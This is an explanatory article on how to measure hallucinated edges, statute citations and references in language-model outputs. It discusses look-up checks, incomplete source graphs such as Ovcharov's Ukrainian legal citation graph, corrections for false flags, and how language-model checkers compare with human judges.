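In one task from *GraphInfer-Bench*, the model reads a list of a small graph's nodes and edges and says whether an edge connects two given nodes. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 119 of 120 questions correctly (99.2%), while GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning effort, answered 94 of 120 correctly (78.3%). The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the low effort setting probably lowered GPT-5's score.

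The task also makes the look-up easy because the question names the edge. The models in the colouring study made their errors while working on something else and having to keep track of many edges at once. A model that can answer a direct question about an edge may still invent one in a long argument.

*GTBench* (2026), which tests models on graph theory, comes closer to that situation. On one group of problems that require tracing an algorithm step by step, GPT-5 got 57.1% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 38.1%. In most failures (89% for GPT-5 and 85% for Claude), the model chose the right method but made a mistake carrying it out. These mistakes include miscounted edges, wrong labels and unfinished traces, so the figures do not give a rate for invented edges. Claude repeated 11 of 13 errors when tested again, which suggests many were systematic.

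These results show that at least some models from 2025 and 2026 still lost track of edges in small graphs. They do not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 invent edges more or less often than DeepSeek-R1 did. Heyman and Zylberberg have published their code, prompts and responses, so someone could find out by running the colouring problems on those models.

### Three current designs

Developers now build look-up checks into systems that answer questions or annotate text. Three recent examples differ in what they test and how they handle items that fail.

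Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Enhanced Heterogeneous Graph RAG for Academic Question Answering*, check answers about researchers, papers and the places where papers appear. Their system first retrieves part of a graph and writes an answer. A language model then tags the entities, relations and attributes in that answer. The system links the entities to nodes by comparing both spelling and embeddings, looks for the relations among the retrieved edges, and compares attributes such as years with the stored values. It combines the results into one score:

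consistency = β₁ × entity score + β₂ × relation score + β₃ × attribute score

The three weights (β₁, β₂ and β₃) set how much each part counts. If the total falls below a threshold, the system writes a new answer, up to twice, or reports that it is uncertain.

A single score makes it easy to decide whether to try again, but a good result on one part can hide a bad result on another. Suppose the weights are equal and an answer has only real entities and correct attributes, but one of its two relations is false. It scores 1 for entities, 0.5 for relations and 1 for attributes. The total is 0.83, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the answer. Jia and colleagues do not state the weights or the threshold they used. They report that the check improved the final answers, but not how often it was right about individual items.

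*From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents GSPELL, a method for explaining why a graph neural network put a node into a certain category, such as why it classified a product as sports equipment. A language model receives a numbered list of nearby nodes and states whether each one supports the classification. GSPELL then looks up the nodes the language model mentions and deletes from the explanation any that the network did not use.

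The node numbers make linking almost trivial, so this check should rarely confuse one node with another. But it tests only whether a node exists, so a real node that the language model describes wrongly stays in the explanation. Baghershahi and colleagues report the size of the finished explanations and how well they reproduce the network's decisions, but their main results do not include how many nodes GSPELL deleted.

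The third design also checks quotations. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents carry out research tasks. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn the record of each task into a graph, with hypotheses, tests and evidence as nodes. Claude had to attach a quotation from the record to every node and edge. A program then checked whether the quotation appeared word for word in the cited message, whether both ends of each edge existed, and whether the edge joined a permitted combination of types. For example, an edge could show a test producing evidence, but not the reverse.

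The checks produced 25,369 warnings. About 82% were for quotations that did not match the record exactly, and 11% were for forbidden combinations. The program deleted the forbidden edges but kept and marked the items with faulty quotations. Another passage in the paper states that graphs which failed any check were discarded, which is inconsistent with this. The table of warnings does not include the total number of quotations checked, so readers can't turn the counts into a rate.

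Anyone can repeat an exact comparison, but a changed comma fails it just as an invented sentence does. It also doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the edge.

### Deleting items before scoring

Deleting nonexistent nodes makes sense for GSPELL's users, who have no use for them. But a validity rate calculated after the deletion is meaningless. Only items that passed the check remain, so every system scores 100% by the program's own standard, however many items it invented.

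In an extreme case from *GraphInfer-Bench*, a system called InstructGLM had to sort each graph's nodes into groups. The graphs had 50 to 100 nodes, but InstructGLM consistently assigned about 500, writing lines such as "Node 511: Community 0" for nodes that did not exist. Even if it had included every real node, at most 10% to 20% of the nodes in its answers could have been valid.

The scoring program keeps only the nodes that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, then measures how well the two groupings agree, so the 400 or more invented nodes have no effect on the score. InstructGLM still averaged only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a system that grouped the real nodes perfectly and added 400 invented ones would get a full score.

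Peng and colleagues had a good reason for this choice, since they wanted to measure grouping and needed the same set of nodes on both sides. They describe the invented nodes in an appendix, but a reader who looks only at the main results table would not learn of them.

The same thing can happen without any deletion if a system rewrites its answer until it passes. Suppose 30% of a system's drafts fail the check and each new draft is an independent attempt. With two retries, as in the design by Jia and colleagues, only 2.7% of questions would still have a failing draft. This helps users, but it does not mean that the language model invents items in only 2.7% of its answers. If the developers removed the check, the failure rate would return to 30%.

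Deleting items that fail the check can also damage an answer. If the check wrongly rejects a real item, the user loses correct evidence and has no way of knowing. Even a correct rejection may leave in place the sentence that relied on the item. In the elephant example, a program could remove the deer from the list of nodes but leave "a deer is standing in the bushes" in the text above it.

Researchers can avoid the measurement problem by saving the model's first output and scoring it before any filter or retry. They can then report that score alongside the rate for the finished answers and the number of items removed. In the elephant example, they would report six items cited, three removed, and a validity rate of 50% before removal.

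## What happens when the source structure is incomplete?

A look-up check can reject a real item because the source structure has no record of it, even when the check extracts and matches every claimed item correctly. How much a missing record proves depends on the source and the question.

### Closed and open sources

A source is closed if anything missing from it is false by definition. A graph given in a prompt is closed, so a cited edge that isn't in the graph is invalid even if the fact it expresses is true in the world.

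A source is open if an item may be missing only because nobody recorded it. A bibliographic database is open when the question is whether a paper exists, since no database lists every paper, but closed when the question is whether the database contains a certain record. The look-up is equally exact in both cases. Researchers are wrong to treat a failed look-up in an open source as proof that the model made something up.

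Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, describe a record that shows a piece of software passed its tests but doesn't mention whether anyone approved its release. Under the open-world assumption the approval is unknown, and under the closed-world assumption there was none. A third rule, the local closed-world assumption, treats missing facts as false only for the kinds of fact that the record's keeper has declared complete. A company registry might be complete for current directors but not for former addresses, so an answer that named an unlisted director would count as an error, but one that gave an unlisted former address would not. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys formal ways to declare completeness.

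A complete source must also cover everything the question asks about. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The user has a list of titles, none of which contains that phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if it is the first 20 results of a search or a complete index of only the main track.

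Language models often get this wrong even when the prompt states the rule. In tests by Belardinelli and colleagues, Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly treated a missing fact as false in only 57% of the cases where the prompt declared that kind of fact complete, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in almost 100%. The designer of a look-up check can avoid the problem by writing the rule into the program.

Most checks of generated references rely on open sources. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools and found that limited database coverage was one of the tools' main weaknesses. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false flags.

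Web addresses have the same problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts an address as hallucinated if it doesn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy of it. By this rule, between 3% and 13% of the addresses from ten systems were hallucinated. The rule would also count the address of a real page as hallucinated if the page disappeared before the archive copied it.

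Checking a second source can keep some correct answers from being marked as hallucinations. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares generated facts about philosophers with Wikidata, and its program counts a mismatched value as a hallucination only if DBpedia, another public knowledge graph, doesn't have it either. For example, the model gave Kuno Fischer's date of birth as 22 April 1824, while Wikidata has 23 July. Wikidata also lists no one who influenced Fischer, so the first comparison counted the model's answers, Hegel and Kant, as errors. An empty field like this is more likely a gap in the data than evidence that Fischer had no influences, and a second graph may well have the same gap.

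### One set of answers, two versions of a graph

*Citation Grounding* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how far incomplete coverage can shift a hallucination rate. Ovcharov gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Pixtral Large, Amazon Nova Pro and Amazon Nova Lite) 100 Ukrainian legal queries across seven areas of law and instructed them to cite specific articles of statutes.

A program extracted the cited articles from the 400 answers and looked them up in a graph that links Ukrainian court decisions to the articles they cite. An article passed if at least one decision in the graph cited it. Each model's score is the share of citations that passed in each answer, averaged over its answers.

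| | Sparse version | Dense version |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | 467,000 | about 331 million |
| Scores of the four models | 0.791 to 0.855 | 0.989 to 0.999 |
| Apparent hallucination rate | 15% to 21% | 0.1% to 1.1% |

Both columns used the same answers, extraction program and scoring rule. They differed only in the graph, and the models ranked in a different order in each column.

The first version of the paper reported only the sparse result. It described a graph with 502 million edges, but the program looked up citations in a table of 467,000 records. A reader who saw only the larger number would have assumed the coverage was excellent.

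Ovcharov also checked 54 distinct citations flagged using the sparse version against a database of legislation, and all of them were real. They came from a fifth system, LEX Chat, rather than from the four models in the table. LEX Chat retrieves court decisions and legislation before it answers. One of its answers cited Article 42 of the Criminal Procedure Code, on the rights of suspects, six times, and the program flagged all six references. The article exists, but the sparse version lacked it. Ovcharov attributed this to courts' tendency to cite more specific articles.

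The legislation database was also incomplete. At first it contained 32 of the 54 citations, and the other 22 turned up only after Ovcharov added the missing Family Code and Labor Code. Without these additions, those real citations would have looked like confirmed fabrications.

Nobody checked the sparse graph's flags for the four models one by one in the same way, but the dense graph contains 1,104 of the 1,108 articles the models cited. Of the four articles it flagged, two were fabrications, with numbers beyond the last article of their code. One was a real article that the graph still lacked, and Ovcharov could not classify the fourth.

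The dense version of the graph also includes constitutional articles that do not exist. Ukraine's Constitution has 161 articles, but the program that extracted articles from the text of decisions made mistakes and added some with numbers outside that range. An invented citation could match one of these entries and pass, so there may be more fabrications than the four flagged.

### Why rarely cited articles went missing

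A simple formula explains most of the difference between the two versions. Suppose courts have cited an article k times, and each of those citations has the same independent chance p of being in the sparse version. The article is missing only if all k citations are missing, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that it is present is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The sparse version had 467,000 of about 331 million records, so p is about 0.0014. An article with 100 citations is present with probability 1 − 0.9986¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 citations, the probability is about 75%. An article needs almost 500 citations to have an even chance of being present.

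The same formula shows how coverage improves as the graph grows:

| Times courts have cited the article | 467,000 records | 9.6 million records | 54 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 25% | 83% |
| 100 | 13% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 75% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The two larger sizes come from Ovcharov's simulations, in which every model's score came within 0.05 of its final value with about 9.6 million records and within 0.02 with about 54 million. The sparse version had only about one-twentieth of the records needed to come within even 0.05.

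On a sparse graph, the score partly measures how well known the cited articles are. A model that finds the exact article for an unusual case may score worse than one that cites only the best-known provisions.

To test this explanation, Ovcharov simulated sparse graphs by drawing citation records at random from the dense version, then scored the same answers against them. The simulated scores came within 0.018 of the originals. Because the simulation used only the number of records in the sparse version, not which articles it contained, the close match is strong evidence that low coverage caused the low scores.

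### Why the first result looked right

In the sparse scores, every system got 1.00 on constitutional law, while scores on family law ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. Courts cite the Constitution constantly, so its articles would appear in even a small sample of citations. The gap may therefore reflect which articles the sample covered, even though it looks like a plausible difference in how well the models know the two areas of law.

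Ovcharov's overall rate of 13% to 21% (including LEX Chat) also looked like independent confirmation of an earlier study of legal research tools, which had found false citations in 17% to 33% of responses. LEX Chat had the highest score, as one would expect of a system that retrieves its sources.

Even after the check of the 54 flags, the first version of Ovcharov's paper concluded that the method was conservative, meaning that it flagged some real citations but would catch every fabricated one. The later version withdraws this conclusion. If every checked flag turns out to be false, the flags are not evidence of hallucination.

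Ovcharov notes in retrospect that every check gave a plausible answer, but that nobody tried changing the graph while keeping everything else fixed. Other researchers can run a version of this test before they publish, even without a larger graph, by deleting a random half of their records and scoring the answers again. If the hallucination rate rises sharply, it probably depends on coverage, and more records would probably lower it.

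### No coverage that ranked the models

Ovcharov also tested whether the scores could rank the four models, by resampling whole queries with all their citations. The scores could not separate any pair of models with 95% confidence at any coverage. On the sparse version, the differences were larger but very uncertain. On the dense version, almost every citation passed, and the differences, around 0.01 or less, were too small to detect with 100 queries.

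The sparse ranking was also fragile because it depended on how the scores were combined. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score of the four models, 0.855. But in the counts first published, only 354 of its 483 citations passed, a pooled rate of 73%, which was the lowest of the four. Ranking the models by pooled rate would have moved it from first place to last without any change to the graph.

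Ovcharov concludes that an existence check cannot both give correct verdicts and tell systems apart at any level of coverage. The experiment supports this for models that seldom invent article numbers, but the conclusion is too broad as a general rule. In the 2024 audit of scene-graph answers, the source was closed, and existence alone separated a system with 12% valid edges from one with 76%. An existence check against a dense source can rank systems if some invent many items and others few.

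Ovcharov acknowledges that the study covers only one country, where the law is organized in codes. Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse in countries where lawyers mainly cite earlier cases, because databases of cases have more gaps than databases of statutes, but the study does not test this. Ovcharov also notes that small differences between the models might become clear with more than 100 queries.

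The simulation assumes that every citation is equally likely to enter the graph. In practice, collectors add whole decisions, often one court or one year at a time. If a collector starts with the criminal courts, an article of family law could be missing even though courts have cited it 10,000 times, and the formula would still put its chance of being present at almost 100%. The simulation matched the real sparse version at one size, which suggests that the assumption is tolerable at that size, but Ovcharov has not tried sampling by court or by year.

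The program also recognizes citations only to the Constitution and 16 codes, so a model could cite a nonexistent article of any other law without losing a point.

### Scoring a system against its own corpus

LEX Chat's lead on the sparse version, with 0.873, is also questionable because LEX Chat retrieves decisions from the national register of court decisions, the same register Ovcharov used to build the graph. When LEX Chat copies a citation from a retrieved decision, it copies something a court has cited, which is what the graph records. A competitor that finds a correct but rarely cited article in the text of the statute is more likely to be falsely flagged.

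This scoring is circular because the same corpus supplies the answers and is used to check them. It favours the system that uses the corpus, and it hides errors in the corpus. If a decision in the register contains a misprinted article number, LEX Chat may repeat it, and the check against the graph may mark it correct. Ovcharov's later comparison covers only the four models that do not retrieve from the register.

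Answers without citations may also have raised LEX Chat's score, because the paper's definition gives them a perfect score. The program found no citations in 21 of LEX Chat's 100 answers, compared with six for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the published averages follow the paper's definition, excluding these answers gives 0.839 for LEX Chat and 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which reverses their order.

Circularity can also develop over time, as invented items enter the databases that people use for checking. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Their program accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title, so an invented reference will pass if several authors copy it.

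An independent source avoids both kinds of circularity. For statutes, it could be the official text of the codes, which does not depend on what courts or models have cited. For academic papers, it could be the publishers' records.

### Keeping the version that produced the score

Nobody can now repeat the sparse-graph half of Ovcharov's comparison, because a routine update overwrote that version of the graph ten weeks after the evaluation. The first version of the paper gave its record count, but the number of court decisions it covered is a later estimate. Others can still check the dense-graph half, because Ovcharov has released the list of articles in that version, along with the answers, the extracted citations and the code.

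When scores come from different versions of a graph, a model may seem to improve from one year to the next only because the graph has grown. Researchers can prevent this by freezing a snapshot, a dated copy of the source structure that no later update can change. Ovcharov recommends publishing the number of edges, the number of decisions and the collection date with every score, and not comparing scores from different snapshots.

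When a source is too large to copy, or its owner doesn't allow copying, researchers can instead save the result of each look-up, with the date and any matching record. These saved results aren't enough to score new answers, but they let readers see why each item passed or failed.

### Re-checking a sample of the flags

When a source is open and nobody can complete it, researchers can estimate how many of its flags are false. They draw a random sample of flagged items, search for each one by other means, and adjust the rate:

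corrected rate = flagged rate × (1 − share of sampled flags that were real).

If a program flags 20% of items and a quarter of the sampled flags turn out to be false, the corrected error rate is 15%. This corrects only for false flags. Finding the errors the program missed requires checking a sample of the items it passed.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the audit of references from ten models, includes such a re-check. Its program searched three bibliographic databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more counted as confirmed and 65 to 79 as probable, while anything lower counted as hallucinated. The author then had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each group:

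| Group | Found to be real |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 75 of 75 |
| Probable | 71 of 75 |
| Hallucinated | 8 of 75 |

About 11% of the lowest group were real, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 20%. Some of these false flags may come from parsing or matching errors rather than missing records, but the correction works either way.

The middle row, the probable group, matters more because it makes up 58% of all the references counted as hallucinated. Only confirmed references count as real in the audit's headline hallucination rates, even though almost all the references sampled from the probable group existed. If we apply the re-check's results to each group separately, the overall hallucination rate falls from 42% to about 17%. Counting probable matches as real also changes the ranking, with GPT-5-nano dropping from second place to fifth.

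The re-checker was a language model and may have made mistakes. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), people checked the references that a program had flagged in 2,950 conference papers, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one hallucinated reference in it. They called a reference hallucinated only if they could find no such work, or if at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, did not match any reliable source. Rao and colleagues report that 295 papers, a tenth of those checked, had hallucinated references.

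A re-check can also cover items that a program could not classify. In one of their experiments, Rao and colleagues had about 5,900 web addresses that returned neither a normal page nor a standard "not found" error. They opened 600 of these in an automated browser and found that 89% led to working sites, many of which had blocked the program. Counting all the undecided addresses as broken would therefore have greatly overstated how many were broken. The browser check did not cover the addresses already classified as hallucinated, so it doesn't show how many of those were real pages that the archive had missed.

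### Subtracting the rate from before language models

Another remedy is to take the current share of references that a program fails to match and subtract the share from before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few authors could have got an invented reference from a language model before then, so the earlier failures came mostly from typing errors, parsing errors and gaps in the databases. This method doesn't require researchers to judge individual references.

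Zhao and colleagues searched two large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and matched 95.1% of them. Removing items that were not academic works left 2.33% unmatched, and extracting the titles again more carefully reduced this to 1.54%. They then looked up the remainder in Google Scholar.

The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025, the estimated excess over the earlier rate was:

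| Corpus | Content | Excess unmatched references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | working papers, mainly in social science and law | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | biomedical journal articles | 0.27% |

Before the subtraction and cleaning, the first search left 4.9% of references unmatched, more than ten times the excess for arXiv.

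The method assumes that the ordinary failure rate would have stayed the same without language models. If authors cited more reports and web pages that databases don't list, or if the databases fell behind on new papers, the excess would include real references. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Within arXiv, the excess was higher in fields where more of the writing showed signs of language-model use (correlation 0.44). The method also can't identify which references are invented, so an editor could not use it to reject a paper.

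There are no chatbot answers from before language models to compare against, but researchers could run the same program on human-written citations known to be real. In the Ukrainian case, lawyers could have answered the same 100 queries. If the sparse graph had flagged 15% of their correct citations, a similar rate for a model would not have been evidence that it invented anything. The comparison works only if the lawyers cite articles about as obscure as the model's, because the formula gives well-known articles a much better chance of being in the graph.

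## Can a language model judge what a look-up cannot?

A look-up check can confirm that the edge (elephant, in, bushes) is in a graph, but not that it supports the sentence "The elephant is eating the bushes." That depends on what the sentence means. Paraphrases cause the same problem, because no list can cover every wording a model might use.

Many researchers use a language model to judge claims that a look-up cannot check, giving it the claim and the evidence together. The model can handle wording that fixed rules don't cover, but it also makes mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

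### How a model checker works

A program or language model first splits the answer into single claims. A program then writes the relevant triples as plain sentences, such as "The elephant is in the bushes." The checker compares each claim with these sentences and labels it supported, contradicted or not stated.

Here are three invented claims about a graph with a large grey elephant in green bushes:

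| Claim | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The elephant is surrounded by greenery. | supported | follows from the edge and the colour of the bushes |
| The elephant is brown. | contradicted | the graph has a grey elephant |
| The elephant is eating the bushes. | not stated | the graph gives only its location |

The checker needs all the evidence for a claim at once. In the earlier question about a conference sponsored by PLS Inc, the right answer follows from two triples together, one for the sponsor and one for the type of event. A checker that compared the answer with each triple separately would reject the answer both times. Some evaluations do judge each piece of evidence separately. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a sentence counts as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it alone.

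Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the context that shows what each claim refers to. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that compares two phones and then adds "Its body is made of titanium", which is true of only one of them. Some systems rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, but this requires extra processing and can introduce errors. *ContextCheck* instead gives the checker all the earlier sentences of the answer.

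Yin and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to work this way. They measured it with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, where 100 is perfect. On three new test sets of sentences that depend on earlier ones, it beat the best competitor by more than 10 points. On 14 ordinary test sets it scored 73.5, against 72.8 for the best earlier checker of its size, so small checkers still make many mistakes. The first result may be inflated, because for two of the three new test sets they kept only sentences that four language models had labelled identically, which removes many of the hard cases.

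### A language model against fixed rules

Developers also use language models for checks that fixed rules could do. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured the drawbacks of this. In their graphs, the nodes are statements, and each argument links one or more premises to a conclusion. Some arguments also have an exception, a premise that, if accepted, blocks the argument.

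The study started with 112 short texts whose argument graphs people had drawn by hand. The graphs contained 576 statements and 385 arguments in total. A program made copies of these graphs, each with one fault of a known type. The language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reviewed every original and faulty graph three times, at a setting that keeps random variation low, for a total of 1,548 reviews.

| Fault added to the graph | Faulty graphs | Found in at least one run | Found in all three runs |
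|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items have the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to an item that does not exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Statements support one another in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model did well, even on circular support, which it could find only by following a chain of links. The validator, a program with fixed rules, found all 404 faults. This was expected, because the researchers wrote its rules for these types of fault and discarded the one faulty copy on which it reported something else.

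The validator and the model differed on the 112 original graphs, all of which were correct. The validator accepted them all, while the model flagged 11 (9.8%). With so few graphs, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%. The model's verdict on seven graphs (6.2%) changed between runs on identical input. The model typically took about 2.8 seconds to review a graph, compared with about one millisecond for the validator.

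Exceptions caused some of the errors. The model sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it, and then called the argument self-defeating. It objected to 13.8% of the graphs with exceptions and 5.6% of the others, which match 8 of 58 graphs and 3 of 54. Chance could explain this difference.

Objecting to 9.8% of correct graphs matters more when faults are rare. In a batch of 1,000 graphs of which 50 are faulty, a reviewer with these error rates would find about 49 of the faults and object to about 93 correct graphs. About two thirds of its objections would be wrong, so a system that sent every rejected graph back for revision would mostly be revising correct graphs.

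### Which check should do which job

Bąba and Chudziak propose ordering the checks by reliability and cost, so that a graph reaches an expensive check only after it has passed the cheaper ones:

1. Fixed rules check every graph for missing fields, duplicate identifiers, broken links and circles. They also check that each statement appears in the source text.
2. A solver, a program that works out which arguments survive the attacks on them, examines every graph that passes. It blocks a graph that it can't evaluate, and flags one whose main claim is defeated or undecided.
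3. A language model reviews what is left, mainly whether the graph matches the meaning of the text. It also receives the solver's findings.
4. Several models debate a case only if the system's confidence is low. In earlier work by Bąba and Chudziak, debate about confident answers added doubt without making them more accurate.
5. A person decides the cases that the debate does not settle.

For an answer with cited edges, a similar arrangement would look up the edges first and then ask a model only whether the valid ones support the sentence. The model then could not accept an invented edge or reject a real one.

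Such an arrangement works only if someone has specified what each check should enforce. In another experiment, Gemini received the correct structure of each text and filled in further details. The schema (the formal description of what a graph may contain) listed the permitted values for fields such as the type of statement, and Gemini never entered a value outside those lists. The schema did not list the permitted argument schemes, which are standard patterns such as an argument from expert opinion. The instructions only asked Gemini to use a well-known classification. In 27 arguments, spread over 24 of the 112 graphs, Gemini entered something that is not a scheme, such as "undercutter_argument", which names a way of attacking an argument.

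The validator had no list to compare these values with, so it passed them. Bąba and Chudziak argue that the reviewing model could not have found them either, because nobody had given it a criterion. They report no test of this, and the model might have found some of the values. When it reviewed the original graphs, it made 218 complaints about schemes that a program had filled in mechanically, and most were justified. None of the 218 is counted among the 11 mistaken objections. A better remedy is to write the list of schemes into the schema, so that the validator can look the values up.

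The experiment covers one model, one schema and one collection of texts. Its graphs have only three to ten nodes, which may explain why the model found circles so reliably. Other researchers have found that models get worse at this as graphs grow. Bąba and Chudziak have not built the solver stage or tested the five stages together. They propose to leave structural faults to fixed rules and have the language model judge meaning, but they tested the model only on structural faults. Their results therefore do not show how well it would judge meaning.

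### GPT-4o and human judges of citation support

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes, provides a large comparison on the same task of judging whether a cited source supports a sentence. Its sources are passages of text instead of triples.

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's trained judges with OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. Both judged whether the first passage a sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support. The human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels on 22 topics. On another 14, they saw its label and could change it.

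| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from both | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o more lenient | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-4o stricter | 13% | 8% |
| "No support" according to people | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

Agreement of 56% is modest for three labels, and kappa, calculated from the published percentages, would be only about 0.34. Much of the disagreement involved partial support, and merging partial with full support raises the from-scratch agreement to about 75%. Even so, using GPT-4o to measure the share of sentences with no support would have given about half the human rate.

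People and GPT-4o agreed more closely when ranking whole systems. When people worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.89). Averaging over many sentences removes much of the random error, and a checker that is too lenient with every system can still rank them correctly.

#### Did the labels influence the judges?

The rise from 56% to 72% has at least three possible explanations. A judge who sees GPT-4o's label may notice a passage they would otherwise have missed. They may also accept a label they would not have chosen themselves, an effect known as anchoring. And the 14 topics may have been easier than the separate set that people judged from scratch.

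In the published figures, cases in which GPT-4o chose partial support and the person chose none fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while cases in which GPT-4o chose full support and the person chose none went from 5.9% to 6.3%. This suggests that the judges still overruled GPT-4o when the difference was large, but did so less often in borderline cases, where a suggestion is most likely to sway someone.

To measure anchoring, researchers could show human judges the model's label for a random half of the same sentences, deliberately replacing some of those labels with wrong ones. The share of wrong labels that the judges accept would indicate how strong the anchoring is. Without such a test, human labels made by reviewing a model's labels are poor evidence that the model is accurate.

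#### Who was right when they disagreed?

Thakur and colleagues gave another person 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the NIST judges had disagreed, to judge from scratch. For topics that the NIST judges had also judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31%. For the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%.

They take this as a sign that a model can be a reliable alternative to human judges, but the evidence is weaker than that because it rests on one person's opinion of disputed cases only. This person was also lenient, choosing full support for half of the sentences, while the NIST judges most often chose no support and GPT-4o most often chose partial support. A lenient person will tend to side with the more lenient judge, which here was GPT-4o. Llama-3.1 405B also agreed more with GPT-4o than with the NIST judges, but two language models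 may well make the same errors.

GPT-4o treated police and security specialists as the same thing, overlooked the ends of sentences, and rated passages as partial support for a sentence when they only shared its theme. People missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They sometimes rated a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere.

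### Similar scores, different verdicts

Developers often choose a model checker by its score on a public benchmark. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested how much such a score reveals by comparing five checkers, including GPT-4 Turbo and three small MiniCheck models, on 14 sets of claims that people had labelled.

The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The two best checkers scored nearly the same, 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia found that in five of the 14 sets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged.

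Checkers with equal balanced accuracy can also differ in which errors they make more often. On a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but with the two figures almost reversed. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with GPT-4 Turbo's rates would flag 341 claims (32% of 900 plus 53% of 100), and one with those rates exactly reversed would flag 491. The estimated rates of unsupported claims would be 34% and 49%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

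Godbole and Jia compared the checkers' estimates of each system's error rate with the human labels and found errors in both directions. On summaries of media interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated every system's error rate and the other two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were up to 12.9 percentage points too low for single claims and up to 29.8 points too low for the share of summaries with any unsupported claim, because missing one such claim can be enough to count a faulty summary as correct.

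Another test compared the checkers with human labels on which systems differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck about 20%. In each error, the checker either reported a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they showed. No checker reversed the order of two systems that were significantly different.

#### Reliance on shared words

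The checkers tended to accept claims that shared many word pairs with the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also rejected many correct claims that used different words. This reliance on shared wording is a serious weakness for checking triples, because the false claim "the bushes are in the elephant" uses the same words as the true claim "the elephant is in the bushes". A look-up check that compares the direction of the relation will catch that error every time.

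Some checkers can read only a limited amount of text, so a program has to cut a long source into pieces and test the claim against each one. A claim that combines facts from two pieces may then fail against both. The same could happen with a long list of triples if a claim needs two edges that end up in different pieces.

#### Moving the cut-off

Many checkers give each claim a score between 0 and 1 and accept the claim if it scores at least 0.5. Godbole and Jia moved this cut-off until the estimated error rate for one system matched the human labels, and used the new cut-off for five other systems. The estimates were furthest off for texts written from structured data about businesses, which are similar to answers about a table. The average error in the estimates for these texts fell from 15.4 to 6.0 percentage points, and the worst case from 29.7 to 13.1. Choosing the cut-off with the best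 balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse.

The calculations treat the human labels as correct, although Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in data of this kind. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the annotators.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found a similar spread when they applied five checkers to the same cited answers about scientific papers. The checkers rated between about 3% and about 18% of citations as unsupported. They also compared three of the checkers more closely on 300 cited sentences. When one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it in 60% to 80% of cases.

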